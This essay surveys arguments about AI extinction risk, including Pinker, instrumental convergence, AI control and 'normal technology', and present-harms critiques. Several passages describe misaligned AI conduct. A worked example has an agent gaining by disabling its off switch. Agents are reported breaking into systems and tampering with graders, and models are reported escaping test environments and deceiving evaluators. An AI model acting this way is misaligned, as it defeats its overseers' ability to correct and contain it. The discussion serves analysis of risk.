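Pinker also argues that a system's knowledge limits what it can do, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A superintelligence could not deduce the side effects of a new drug from first principles. Someone would have to give the drug to patients and wait. It also could not calculate how a crowd will behave next month, however fast it thinks, if the outcome depends on details nobody has observed.

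The need for physical experiments is a serious difficulty for the most extreme scenarios. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes what he calls the orthodox version, in which a misaligned AI releases self-replicating nanobots that turn everyone to goo. He explains why he isn't fully persuaded. Nobody has built such machines, and getting them to work would probably take many failed attempts, each done in a physical laboratory and limited by the speed of chemical reactions.

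However, a clever person can sometimes learn a lot from existing evidence without a new experiment. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and sceptic about superintelligence, opens his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) with the physicists of 1945 who asked whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They could not safely test this, so they used what they already knew about nuclear reactions and energy loss to work out that the fire would not sustain itself. They reached this new conclusion by reasoning, although, as Pinker would insist, they reasoned from earlier observations.

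Experiments also differ in how long they take. A drug trial takes years, but a program trying to break into a computer can get a result within seconds and try again. AI research falls between the two, since many of its experiments run entirely on computers. Pinker's limit therefore applies much more strongly to biology and physical engineering than to hacking and writing better software. It makes a sudden leap to miraculous technology unlikely, but does not rule out a system that is much better than people at work done on computers.

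Very few people who worry about advanced AI need to assume that it would have "perfect omniscience," as Pinker says they do. Humans came to dominate other large animals while believing many false things. Control depends on whether the machine knows more than its opponents or can use what it knows faster than they can.

Alexander grants that improvement will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a compelling argument for any particular ceiling, including one just below human ability. This is an argument from ignorance, so it is no reason to think the ceiling is high. But there are other reasons to doubt that it sits at human level. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a data centre. Progress in chess engines also did not slow when they reached the strength of the world champion.

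### Pinker's record on language models

Alexander's strongest evidence against Pinker is a list of Pinker's past statements. He says that in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker began to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was.

The second statement comes from a 2022 discussion that included Pinker, Marcus, Alexander and Aaronson. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus, among others, were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fail at simple sums, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger successors to get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 got them right, GPT-5 could do much harder problems,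 and Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

In 2023, Pinker observed that AI models could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and in the evening had also been alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." His observation was fair, but the fault soon disappeared. His prediction is harder to judge, because exponential growth requires a quantity, and Pinker denies that intelligence is one. But readers would ordinarily have taken it to mean that progress would not be dramatic, and in that sense it was wrong.

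Pinker's failed predictions count against his theory, because they followed fairly naturally from it. If an intelligent system is a mechanism suited to particular problems, then a text predictor that can't do arithmetic should need something other than greater scale to learn it. In fact, greater scale provided much of what it needed. Sceptics were partly right, since developers also added new kinds of training, including rewards for correct reasoning. But anyone who now uses the theory to predict that AI will still lack a particular skill in three years should expect to be doubted.

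Pinker's record on AI's capabilities is very weak evidence for or against his other arguments. Whether a machine can add three trophies has no bearing on whether it would seek power, or could keep a power station running after its operators had gone. Someone can be wrong about how capable AI will become and still be right about what it will do. Pinker's record would matter more if his case for unconcern depended on AI staying weak, but his best-known argument is meant to hold even for a machine far more intelligent than people.

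### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker makes that argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He says that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and the end has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, which often favored individuals who fought for status and resources, so people tend to encounter intelligence and ambition together. An engineered machine has no such ancestry, and Pinker sees no reason why it would wish to enslave its makers. He has ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". The phrase puzzled one commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, who thought Pinker had missed the other side's argument.

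The worried side actually agrees with the first half of what he says. Its name for the idea is the orthogonality thesis: any level of ability can serve almost any goal. Think of a program that chooses the action *a* with the best expected score:

choose *a* to maximise E[U(outcome) | *a*]

Here U is a rule that assigns a score to each outcome, and it is separate from the part of the program that searches through possible actions. If you put a minus sign in front of a strong chess engine's score, it will play just as skilfully to lose, because the search doesn't check whether losing is a sensible goal.

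Pinker infers from the separation of goals and intelligence that a brilliant machine need not be ambitious, while Nick Bostrom and others infer that it need not be kind, or even sensible. Both inferences are valid, because the thesis concerns only which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible. Neither side can use it to show how likely any combination is.

Some people reject the orthogonality thesis as a guide to practice. Aaronson thinks of education as a moral improvement, and argues that there would be no reason to do so if greater intelligence made no difference to goals. History gives him some support, although highly educated people have also served terrible causes. His evidence comes entirely from humans, who share a biology and usually have some basic sympathies that education can develop. A language model may be less alien than a paper-clip maker because it has learned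 from an enormous amount of human writing, including moral argument, but it could have learned the vocabulary of morality without the sympathies.

Pinker's second argument in *Enlightenment Now* is about accidents. He finds it incoherent to imagine an AI so brilliant that it can conquer the world and so stupid that it misunderstands a simple request for paper clips. This objection applies to a machine that misunderstands what its owners meant, but a machine can understand what people want without having the goal of providing it. A student who copies an essay knows that the teacher wanted an original one. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation explains how this can happen, so his two arguments conflict. The racing agent that went round in circles was too simple to understand anything. A much more capable one could understand that its developers wanted it to win the race,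 and still go round in circles if training had rewarded only points.

### Power as a means

Pinker's argument against expecting machines to be ambitious does not address instrumental convergence, the idea behind the paper-clip example. Having more resources and staying switched on make most goals easier to achieve, so systems with very different goals would have a reason to seek both.

Imagine an AI agent whose only goal is to keep a company's website online for a year. It has a 95% chance of success if it stays on throughout, and a 60% chance if technicians switch it off and look after the site themselves. There is a one-in-five chance that they will do so. If the agent accepts this, its overall chance of success is

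0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

Being able to disable the off switch raises the agent's chance of success by seven percentage points, to 95%. The increase is the same whether the website sells shoes or raises money for a children's hospital. A copy of the agent on another company's server, or an administrator's password, might add a few more points.

This explains why a machine might resist people when nobody gave it a wish to. Instrumental convergence implies that the machine has something to gain from resisting, but not that the gain outweighs its other goals. Suppose that training has also given the agent a goal of obeying the technicians, and that disobeying them counts for as much as losing ten points. It will then leave the switch alone, because it would gain only seven points by resisting. Many ordinary tasks also end within minutes, and an agent booking a train ticket has little use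 for extra computing power.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026), Arepo, a writer on the forum LessWrong, suspects that instrumental convergence has never been defined precisely enough to predict anything, and thinks that even its best interpretation would be a poor guide to how AI behaves. He places it among categorical predictions that people made before they had evidence, which have a very low success rate. The worry about vagueness is justified, because unless someone says which goals count, how much power a system would seek and what it would give up to get it, an obedient agent and a rebellious one can both seem to fit the thesis.

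Arepo also criticises the use of instrumental convergence to interpret the cyberattacks in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The agents did gain access that nobody had offered them, and access is useful for many goals. But they may equally have learned during training that tampering with the program that grades them is rewarded, a simpler explanation that needs no general theory of power. This explanation still isn't very reassuring, because developers would have produced agents that broke into systems without being asked.

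Both sides can push their arguments too far. Pinker shows that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, but he then treats the danger as dealt with, even though a machine could take control as a means to some mundane goal. His opponents show that control would be useful to a machine, and sometimes write as though it would certainly seek it. To settle the matter, we would need to know how strongly real systems come to hold the goal of accepting correction, and whether that goal survives when the stakes and the machine's abilities are much greater. Reasoning alone can't answer these questions, and the evidence so far is limited and messy.

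The philosopher Tim Crane doubts that there is anything in AI systems that could hold a goal. In an interview with Crane in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), Alex Arnold summarises part of his argument, which is that a mind belongs to an organism with a single point of view, whereas hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting one AI model at the same time. Crane could be right that this rules out a mind, but copies of the model could still steer towards the same outcome because they all have the same training. An ant colony can similarly strip a kitchen of food without having a single point of view.

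### LeCun's alternative

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, has long made the same distinction as Pinker. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and does not come with intelligence. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, but he thinks language models will not lead to such machines. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds AI around "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world.

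He plans to make such machines safe by giving them explicit objectives and guardrails. A machine would predict the results of different actions and pick the one that best meets its objective without breaking any guardrail. For example, a guardrail might prevent a household robot that is holding a knife from moving its arm quickly near a person.

Treating this as a reason not to worry has two problems. First, someone has to write the guardrails, and a capable planner will search for whatever they fail to cover. This is the alignment problem again, and it may be worse than it is for language models, because instrumental convergence applies most directly to a machine that explicitly searches for the best way to reach an objective. Second, LeCun's design could be safer than everything else on the market, but the agents that companies are deploying in 2026 are language models. If he is wrong that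 these are a dead end, his guardrails won't be in them.

### From cleverness to control

Even a machine that had a reason to take control would need a way to do so. Bostrom explained the danger in a 2015 radio interview by comparing people to gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Brock replies in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that the comparison depicts human helplessness without showing how it would come about. Someone arguing for the danger has to identify what the machine could do and explain how that would give it power over people who oppose it.

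Cegłowski makes the same point with emus. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were ruining crops, but failed to stop them. Superior intelligence didn't help the soldiers much. But they gave up after a few weeks because the stakes were low. Humans have wiped out many species when they had a stronger motive, and have wiped out others unintentionally.

For Pinker, the most practical obstacle is AI's dependence on people, who make its chips and generate its electricity. He regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse. It is one of his best arguments. An advanced chip passes through a supply chain that covers several continents and employs a great many people. A machine that killed them all would soon run out of spare parts, so one with any long-term goal would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

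According to Robbins, Alexander's answer is that people will hand over the power. They could do so gradually, as companies automate warehouses, power stations and chip factories to save money. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander wrote with others for the AI Futures Project, the handover comes first. The AI covers open land with factories and solar panels, and only afterwards kills the people it no longer needs.

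This protection therefore lasts only as long as AI depends on people, and there is a commercial reason to end that dependence. Pinker can reply that ending it would take a long time, and that people could see it happening and stop. The strength of that reply depends largely on how quickly robots spread and whether people would object to a power station that ran itself well. Dependence also protects people's lives better than their authority, since a ruler can depend on farmers without having to obey them.

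### Would it kill everyone?

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, published in September 2026, Marcus accepts that superintelligence will probably come one day, but he can't find an argument that it would lead to the death of every human being. He objects that people who warn of extinction tend to describe a machine that could kill everyone and then assume that it would.

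Oliver Kornetzke, a commentator who shares some of the concern, grants for the sake of argument in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (2026) that a superintelligence has goals incompatible with ours and regards us as a threat. He asks why it wouldn't negotiate, manipulate us, or make itself indispensable. If it needed energy and raw materials, the solar system has vastly more of both than the Earth does. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so such a machine would give up almost no energy by leaving it alone.

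The usual reply is that an indifferent machine wouldn't give up even the few resources needed to spare humans. It would also start out on Earth, not in the asteroid belt, and while it was here humans could switch it off or build a rival. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the system kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment". This shows that extermination could consistently serve a machine's goals in a story, but not that it would usually be the solution requiring the fewest resources. A machine with even a slight preference for keeping humans alive could probably spare the resources to do so. Marcus is right that the step to extermination needs its own argument, and the existing arguments for it are weak.

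But several of the peaceful options on Kornetzke's list would be disasters. He suggests that a superintelligence might manipulate people or make itself impossible to control. Either would mean that humans had lost control of their future, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent. Premises 4 and 5 of the argument for concern could therefore be true even if nobody died. People could go on living comfortably while machines ran the courts, the banks and the armed forces, but have no way to change a policy that harmed them.

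Surveys of researchers reflect this broader definition. Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of the 1,580 researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That answer does not show how many of them expected deaths, so a critic of the extinction claim can agree with the forecast, and quoting it as a forecast of extinction would be misleading. Marcus's objection still applies in full to narrower claims such as Evan Hubinger's estimate, which was about the death of all humans.

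### Numbers without frequencies

Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Six weeks before the start of 2027, he also noted that *AI 2027* had given that year as the most likely one when it was published, though its authors' median dates were later. However, *AI 2027* places the extermination in mid-2030, so an uneventful start to 2027 will not refute it.

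Pinker made an earlier complaint about method, in a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted with qualified approval in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused the worried community of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another" in a long chain of abstract reasoning. Long chains do multiply uncertainty, but how long the chain is depends partly on who describes it. Alexander's reply to Pinker on intelligence has about three links, while *AI 2027* has dozens because it is a story with dates and named systems. Nearly all of those dozens could be wrong without people being any safer.

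Pinker is right that one in four is a judgement and not a measurement, because we have no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. But "preposterous" also expresses a probability, presumably a very low one, and Pinker has no more data for it than Alexander has for his figure. Freitas-Groff (2018) made a related point in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* about the many failed prophecies of doom that Pinker likes to cite. They are a reason to be suspicious of the next prophecy, but they don't justify dismissing every such warning, and a person can think the risk is small and still want to spend something on reducing it.

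Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to Robbins's scorecard, both say AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable for the harm they cause and a state-backed self-regulatory body, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability suits the accidents Pinker expects, because afterwards there is still a company that can pay and a victim who can be compensated. It would do less to prevent an accident that left courts unable to enforce their judgments, so anyone who thinks such an accident is likely has to favour rules that apply before the machine is built.

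## The view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. Their case therefore avoids a weakness in Steven Pinker's, which lost force whenever a new model did something he had thought unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations can change only so fast. They also think that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, rather than while a developer is building it, which would give society many chances to steer it.

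The word "normal" in "AI as normal technology" has misled many readers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and says he doesn't mean it is like a hammer or a toothbrush. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had also conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect something close to artificial general intelligence within a few decades, and questions whether even the Industrial Revolution is a big enough comparison. Watters (2026) also rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in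 education.

### From invention to reorganisation

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their model from research on how earlier technologies spread. Narayanan divides the process into four stages in his slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
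| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps professionals | Unreliability, and the last details of a working product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

On this view, invention can be very quick, but turning a method into a product takes longer because people have to be able to rely on it. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because each expansion had to be safe. Office work is less dangerous than driving, but much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten,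 so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, separately in each firm.

Early adoption depends on habits. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, labour productivity as a whole rises by between

0.5% × 0.25 ≈ 0.1% and 3.5% × 0.25 ≈ 0.9%

The survey behind these numbers dates from 2024, and use has grown a great deal since. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI had introduced them, but that their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A new default setting changed what users did, so some barriers to adoption are weaker than they look.

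Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the standard example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and redesigned the building around a production line. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Commercial power stations opened in 1882, but according to the blog post *AI's three stage revolution*, electricity supplied only 25% of the energy factories used in 1909. The effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to appear in the statistics. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found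 that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

The analogy is weak in places, partly because AI tools run on computers that offices already have, so nobody has to wait for a building to wear out. AI can also do some of the reorganising, for instance by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that earlier technology has already sped up the parts of work that were easy to speed up, and that the remaining bottlenecks are often institutional. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. In law, competition can cancel the gain, because if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, the case is no closer to a verdict. This reply is persuasive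 for courts, hospitals and governments, but less so for a new company that organises its work around AI from the start.

### Evidence on work and uptake

Software is a good test of the theory because programmers adopted AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and find users.

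A simple calculation shows how strong such bottlenecks can be. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), and that nothing else changes. Releases then rise by a factor of

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

Even if coding were instantaneous, the number of releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. That limit would be higher if AI also learned to do the reviewing and testing, and 30% more releases is already a large change for a technology this young.

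Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a similar gap between benchmarks and work when it gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

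Models are also less reliable than their headline scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, completes the whole task in only about 54% of attempts (0.97²⁰). Real agents can catch some of their mistakes. The exam also exaggerates the models' unreliability, because it was built from questions that some model had already got wrong.

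These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the obstacles will last for decades. Two Claude models had already reached a contractor's level on Epoch's task of analysing a data centre. Better models may fix the unreliability of current ones, but they may do little about slow courts and cautious hospitals.

Consumers have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can release a product to a billion people at once, but the economy changes only when people use it heavily for important tasks. They also observed in 2025 that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million users to only 200 million in the year after its launch, though the total has since risen sixfold. Their distinction still holds, because asking a chatbot for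 a recipe every week does little to change how anyone works.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, is a more important question than intelligence. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI, rather than with people working unaided.

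Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe as a causal chain in which greater capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to loss of control. Alignment research mostly tries to ensure that a powerful system will not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power. A system might plan deliveries better than any human, for example, and still have no authority to buy a truck. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction between capability and power.

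In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people. They grant that chess is an exception, since a human working with a chess engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to speed, which they think is decisive in few other tasks. To make their claim testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

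The history of chess is less reassuring than they suggest. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers, and argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest computer. By about 2013, the human no longer added anything. AI has also far surpassed human methods at predicting the shapes of proteins, another task that doesn't depend on speed. People with AI will always be at least as capable as AI alone, but this means little once the people contribute nothing.

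The two predictions have not clearly failed. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models beat the median member of the public at forecasting, and expects them to match the best human forecasters by about mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction that AI won't outperform them, but a small further improvement could. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. However, people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to an earlier test in which people gave up at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

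### Control without alignment

Most discussion of controlling AI focuses on two methods: training a model to behave well, and having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think both have limited use. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords, and a person who must approve thousands of actions will soon approve them without looking. They prefer the many methods in between, most of which engineers already use for other systems.

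An online shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can adopt safeguards that don't depend on the agent having the right goals. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the agent can issue refunds of up to £100 but can't open the payroll system. A *circuit breaker* halts all payments if refunds suddenly reach ten times their usual level. A *fail-safe* sends every request to a human if the software malfunctions. Auditors test the agent before the shop starts using it and periodically afterwards, and the shop has a few days to reverse any payment the agent makes.

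Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, just as watching machines became part of factory work. They also expect companies to want it, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They answer the paper-clip argument by saying that no organisation gives a new system great power straight away. If a robot broke traffic laws or shoplifted to fetch paper clips quickly, its developers would redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

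A system that behaves well only during testing would get past this filter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and keep outside defences in case they miss something. In the guide, they say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

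That is hard to believe after summer 2026, when models at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. A test environment is the kind of outside control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If the companies that built the models could not contain them, a hospital or a small bank may not be able to either. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that engineers should never rely on a single barrier, and that the damage was small. But the damage may have been small because the models were not yet capable of more.

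### Resilience, and the harm that drastic measures could do

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Many of their proposals would help whether or not superintelligence arrives, such as protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, rewards for people who report security flaws, and screening of synthetic biology orders. They also favour competition and openly available models, though they acknowledge that this would make a superintelligence harder to control.

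Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and companies have access to powerful AI. Governments could do this by licensing developers or by banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, such measures would make the world more dangerous. When most software relies on the same few models, a flaw in one of them exposes all the software that uses it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would lose tools that find security flaws, while determined attackers would train their own. Most researchers outside the leading companies could no longer study the best models closely. Nonproliferation would also give a few companies and officials a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit or dominate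 others than about AI acting alone.

*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) adds a practical objection to restricting AI. Nuclear nonproliferation works fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months, so the restrictions would have to grow stricter. As a warning, the paper cites the American government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software, a technology that later became the basis of online banking. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some of this software.

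That example also supports the other side, because the government eventually lifted those restrictions, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If either choice could be a mistake, that is a reason to favor the one people can undo. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that concentrated power is also difficult to take back, and that "abnormal" rules for one technology set a precedent for the next.

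"AI as Normal Technology" argues that estimates of the probability of catastrophe can't settle the debate over AI risk. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then showed that it would miss. But a speculative risk can still deserve an urgent response. Astronomers took YR4 seriously while they were still unsure, and nobody has an equally decisive measurement for AI.

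### Attackers and developers need not wait

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs will be slow but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument for staying calm about misuse therefore depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers.

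The view that AI will spread slowly became harder to defend in the autumn of 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). Many of the October breaches may have involved AI.

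The British findings offer support to both sides. Attackers were using cheap open models, among other tools, which counts against making models freely available. But the agency also said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, which supports the case for resilience. However, schools, hospitals and small government offices must first adopt good practice, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory is that organisations adopt things slowly. Attacks can spread through software before these organisations have found the money and trained their staff to prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe governments' record on resilience so far as underwhelming.

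The most serious objection is that slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from dangers that arise inside an AI company before it releases anything. A developer can use its own model for AI research without customers, sales staff or a regulator's approval, and its employees already know how to use the tool. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged by May. AI may therefore spread fastest among AI developers, where faster work produces more capable AI.

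In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel builds on this possibility. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Superintelligence might then exist while most offices were still learning to use earlier AI systems. The summer's break-outs, though much less serious, also happened during testing, before any customer was involved. Armed forces could also deploy AI without waiting for ordinary businesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

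They reply that a system cannot remove the outside limits on its power by improving its own design. Even a brilliant model in a data centre would need other people's permission, equipment and data to do most things. Like Pinker's point about experiments, this argument is much weaker for hacking, because attackers work by getting around permissions. In a footnote in the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

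### Their position since mid-2026

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement, and in September 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to it. They have since given it more attention. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a good answer to worries about unemployment, but it has little bearing on loss of control, which could happen before anyone loses a job.

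Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, want resilience to become central, and describe alignment as one of many defences. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they ask whether testing could be faster and more efficient.

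One of STABL's main projects measures progress towards recursive self-improvement, to give early warning of its effects. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the usual tests favour AI because a computer can check the answers, and that models do far worse on long, open-ended work. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. They plan to repeat the trial regularly with better models. Patel draws the opposite conclusion from AI's rapid progress on checkable problems. Who is right depends largely on how much of AI research consists of experiments that a computer can score. If most of it does, agents could speed up AI development long before they can write a paper that satisfies a reviewer. STABL's warning might then come late, particularly if its researchers can test only models that companies have already released.

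## The view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves the companies

Some critics object mainly to the attention that forecasts about superintelligence receive. Two of the best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They argue that attention is limited and should go to the harms AI is already causing, and that warnings of extinction benefit the companies that issue them. These claims are separate, since attention could go to the wrong problem even if no company benefited, and a company could benefit from a warning that was true.

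### Harms that already have victims

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* three days after the Future of Life Institute released its pause letter in March 2023. They replied that the letter addressed none of the harms then under way, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

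Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, gives a longer list that includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Even the filters that stop a chatbot from producing vile material depend on low-paid contractors who read and label such material all day.

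Many of these harms fall on people with little power. Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google and co-signed the reply to the letter, called ignoring such harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries and points to Kenya, which suffered from organised misinformation even before language models. It also reports a milder view from Britain's House of Lords, which thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and could distract policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

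Gebru and colleagues also worry that people who think of an AI system as a powerful mind may hold the system responsible for what it does and forget the company that built and sold it.

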